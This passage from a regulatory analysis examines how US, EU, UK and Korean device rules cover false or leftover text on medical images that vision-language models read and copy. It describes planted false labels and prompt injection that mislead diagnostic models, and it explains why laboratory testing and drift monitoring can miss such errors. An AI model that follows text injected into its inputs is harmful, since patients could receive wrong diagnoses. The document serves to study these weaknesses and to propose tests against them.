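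The paper would have makers test the finished product and not just the model inside it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that prompts, retrieval, guardrails and the user interface can all affect performance. The finished product is the right thing to test for overlays, because cropping alone determined whether Paul and colleagues' skin cancer agent could read the false text.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements of the proposed laboratory testing. None of them, in that summary, mentions text inside images. Four come close:

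| Element | What it probes | Whether it would expose a false label |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and boundaries | Prompt injection, adversarial prompts, drifting out of scope | Probably for a planted instruction, less surely for a false diagnosis |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, order of inputs | Not by repetition alone |
| Calibration | False confidence, failure to defer to a clinician | Only if some test images have false labels |
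| Agentic skills | Recognising errors by tools | Only if the tools receive such images too |

The element that mentions prompt injection covers attempts to push a device beyond its intended task. A model that reads "benign" on an image of a melanoma and answers "benign" is still doing its intended task, but incorrectly. Testing consistency with repeated runs may even favour a model that copies labels. In the skin study, the three commercial VLMs gave almost perfectly consistent answers when the image contained a false word.

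After the laboratory tests, the maker would check the device in conditions closer to real care. One option is to run it on past patients' images, though correct notes on those images could inflate the result. Another is shadow deployment, in which the device processes current cases but the people treating the patient don't see its answers. Shadow deployment is better for testing overlays, because each image arrives with whatever marks it has at that moment. Rare errors in the notes would still be hard to catch.

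RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI by September 2027, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later.

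### The European Union

European law comes closer to covering misleading overlays explicitly. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and two of its provisions are relevant to overlays.

- **Robustness.** Systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.
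- **Cybersecurity.** Systems must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The planted label clearly belongs under cybersecurity. The pathologist's wrong stage was not designed to cause a mistake, so the cybersecurity provision does not cover it. It belongs under robustness if it counts as an error in the system's surroundings, which seems the natural reading. A correct note is harder to place because it contains no error, but it makes a test of the model unreliable, which concerns how the maker measures accuracy.

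None of this binds device makers yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, as National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU's product safety laws, including medical devices, the deadline is now August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act set it a year earlier. Systems already on the market by the deadline are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, so some products could remain exempt from Article 15 well beyond 2028.

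Until then, the main requirements come from the Medical Device Regulation. It puts most software that informs a diagnosis in a class that needs approval by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products for the EU market. That requirement also makes such software high-risk under the AI Act, and the notified body will eventually assess compliance with both laws together. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* mentions a new relief mechanism for particular sectors. That mechanism could change which requirements fall under each law.

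The Medical Device Regulation already requires "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use" from software. It also requires protection against unauthorised access and risk management that covers foreseeable misuse. Makers must reduce risks through safe design first, then protective measures, and finally warnings. If a maker can mask notes left on images or train the model to disregard them, an instruction to "use unmarked images only" should therefore not be enough.

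These duties are broad but have not reliably exposed the problem. The melanoma classifier that treated surgical ink as a sign of cancer had approval for the European market, though under older and looser rules.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In Great Britain it mainly applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require manufacturers to validate software and manage its risks but do not appear to mention inputs made to deceive an AI model. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Great Britain accepts many devices with European approval, and for those the EU's requirements matter more in practice.

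In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Under the principle on testing, developers should consider "measurement inputs, and potential confounding factors". A diagnosis written on a test slide is a clear example of a confounding factor. The principles are not binding, and developers have to identify specific confounders, such as pen marks, themselves.

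More specific British rules are still being prepared. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes officials from both agencies discussing in October 2026 how to build frameworks better suited to generative AI.

### How an accidental note can fall between the rules

| | Pathologist's leftover note | Planted false label |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Performance testing and risk management | Section 524B and cybersecurity guidance |
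| European Union, now | Performance and risk management | Risk management and protection against unauthorised access |
| European Union, from August 2028 | Robustness under Article 15 | Cybersecurity under Article 15 |
| Great Britain | General duties to validate software and manage risk | The same general duties |

In principle, every regulatory regime covers notes left on an image. Risk management covers hazards that a maker can foresee, and pen marks are so common on slides that any maker of pathology software can foresee them.

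A company could still fail to check what its model does with a wrong note on an image, even if each team does a reasonable job. Security staff look for intruders, and in this case there is none. Performance testers draw images from an archive where nearly all the notes are right, so the notes raise the score. Staff who write the risk assessment may record the problem as user error.

Although intent matters legally, a false label gives the model the same input whether it was added by mistake or on purpose, so a single test with false labels can serve both the performance file and the security file. Deliberate attacks need some extra tests, for instance with faint lettering.

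### Chatbots sold without a medical claim

The most striking failures in the skin study came from the consumer versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots like these. The agency regulates products with a medical purpose, not generative AI as such, and the makers of general chatbots do not sell them as tools for diagnosing melanoma.

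If a company put one of these models into an app and marketed it for checking photographs of moles, the app would be a device and the company would need evidence that it worked. Regulators would also look more closely if patients used the app, since patients can rarely check the answer. But when the same patient uploads the same photograph to the chatbot's own website, the company owes the regulator no such evidence. A disclaimer alone does not settle whether the chatbot is a device, because the FDA can also consider advertising and design, but a model that can discuss any picture has no obvious medical purpose.

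Doctors can use the same websites. The FDA does not regulate how they practise medicine, so hospitals decide whether staff may paste a patient's scan into a chatbot. In the EU, a hospital that builds a diagnostic system on a general-purpose model may take on a maker's duties, because the AI Act assigns those duties to anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The Act also imposes duties on the companies behind general-purpose models, including adversarial testing of the most powerful ones. Those tests concern systemic risks, which are unlikely to include a chatbot's tendency to be misled by captions on skin photographs.

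Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper does not address this, and Covington notes that the paper leaves open which generative functions count as devices.

### Authorised devices and what the public can learn about them

At least one country has approved a device that appears to be a VLM. In June 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved M4CXR, made by Deepnoid. According to Kim (2026), it drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of findings. Bizhankook, a Korean news outlet, describes it as a large multimodal model that reasons in steps. It is unclear whether the ministry asked for tests with false text or misplaced marks.

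A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none with generative AI. If so, there is no FDA-authorised VLM whose public summary could report a test with overlays. Innolitics counts differently, citing an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025, which it describes as a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. But that product holds conversations with patients, and Innolitics says a fixed protocol makes the decisions behind them, so it provides no evidence about reading images.

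Products that read images are getting closer to clinical multimodal models. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software built on a foundation model that finds and locates suspected abnormalities, but nothing in the description suggests that it answers in text. The FDA has also granted "breakthrough" status to several tools that draft radiology reports, most recently one from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026), and to a tool from Modella AI that analyses pathology images together with clinical data. This status gives a company more contact with reviewers and faster review, but it does not permit the company to sell the product.

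When the FDA does clear such products, the public summaries may not show much about how they handle overlays. For devices cleared by comparison with an existing product, the rules require a brief discussion of the tests but don't list overlays as a topic to cover. If a summary omits them, the maker may not have run the test, or may have thought it too minor to include. Europe publishes less, because the Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and the highest risk class, and much diagnostic software belongs to neither. A hospital that wants to know how a product handles false text will usually have to ask the maker.

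### Whether regulators should require a specific test

The argument for leaving overlays to general risk management is that makers' existing duties already cover them. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA's proposed stages "essentially describe verification and validation", which every maker must do anyway. A list of named hazards would also never be complete. If regulators required a test for printed words, they could also require tests for motion blur, rotated images and unusual scanners, and a maker might work through the list without thinking about its own product. For example, testing an image classifier that cannot read with the word "benign" would be of little use, but the classifier may badly need a test with rulers.

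The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) raises another objection. It warns that a poorly calibrated framework, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but patients are worse off when useful tools are delayed.

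Innolitics would move much of the effort to monitoring after sale, because a test before sale covers only one version of the model. Drift monitoring is weak against overlay errors, however, because it detects changes in performance, and a model that copies text does so from the first day. Repeating the original benchmark will not help if it had no false labels. A doctor who reviews a sample of cases might notice the problem if the review shows the exact image the model received.

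Lenz also points out that makers derive their pass marks from what they decided the product must do, and that the discussion paper does not explain how to set those goals for generative AI. This favours a specific requirement, though Lenz may not have intended it to. If the maker does not write down that a caption must not change the diagnosis, validation will not check for it. General duties work when makers know the hazard, but they may not know this one because the studies of overlays are recent and scattered across specialties.

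On balance, a narrow requirement seems justified for devices that can read text in medical images. The maker would report results on three versions of each case: one with no label, one with a true label and one with a false label. It would choose labels that match the handwriting, captions or marks in its users' images. This would take a few hundred cases, as a hospital's own audit does, which is a small addition to the rest of the validation. Regulators could put the requirement in guidance or a technical standard, which are easier to revise than a law. An independent body could keep the test images secret so that makers can't train on them, and the FDA has already invited comment on this arrangement in its paper.
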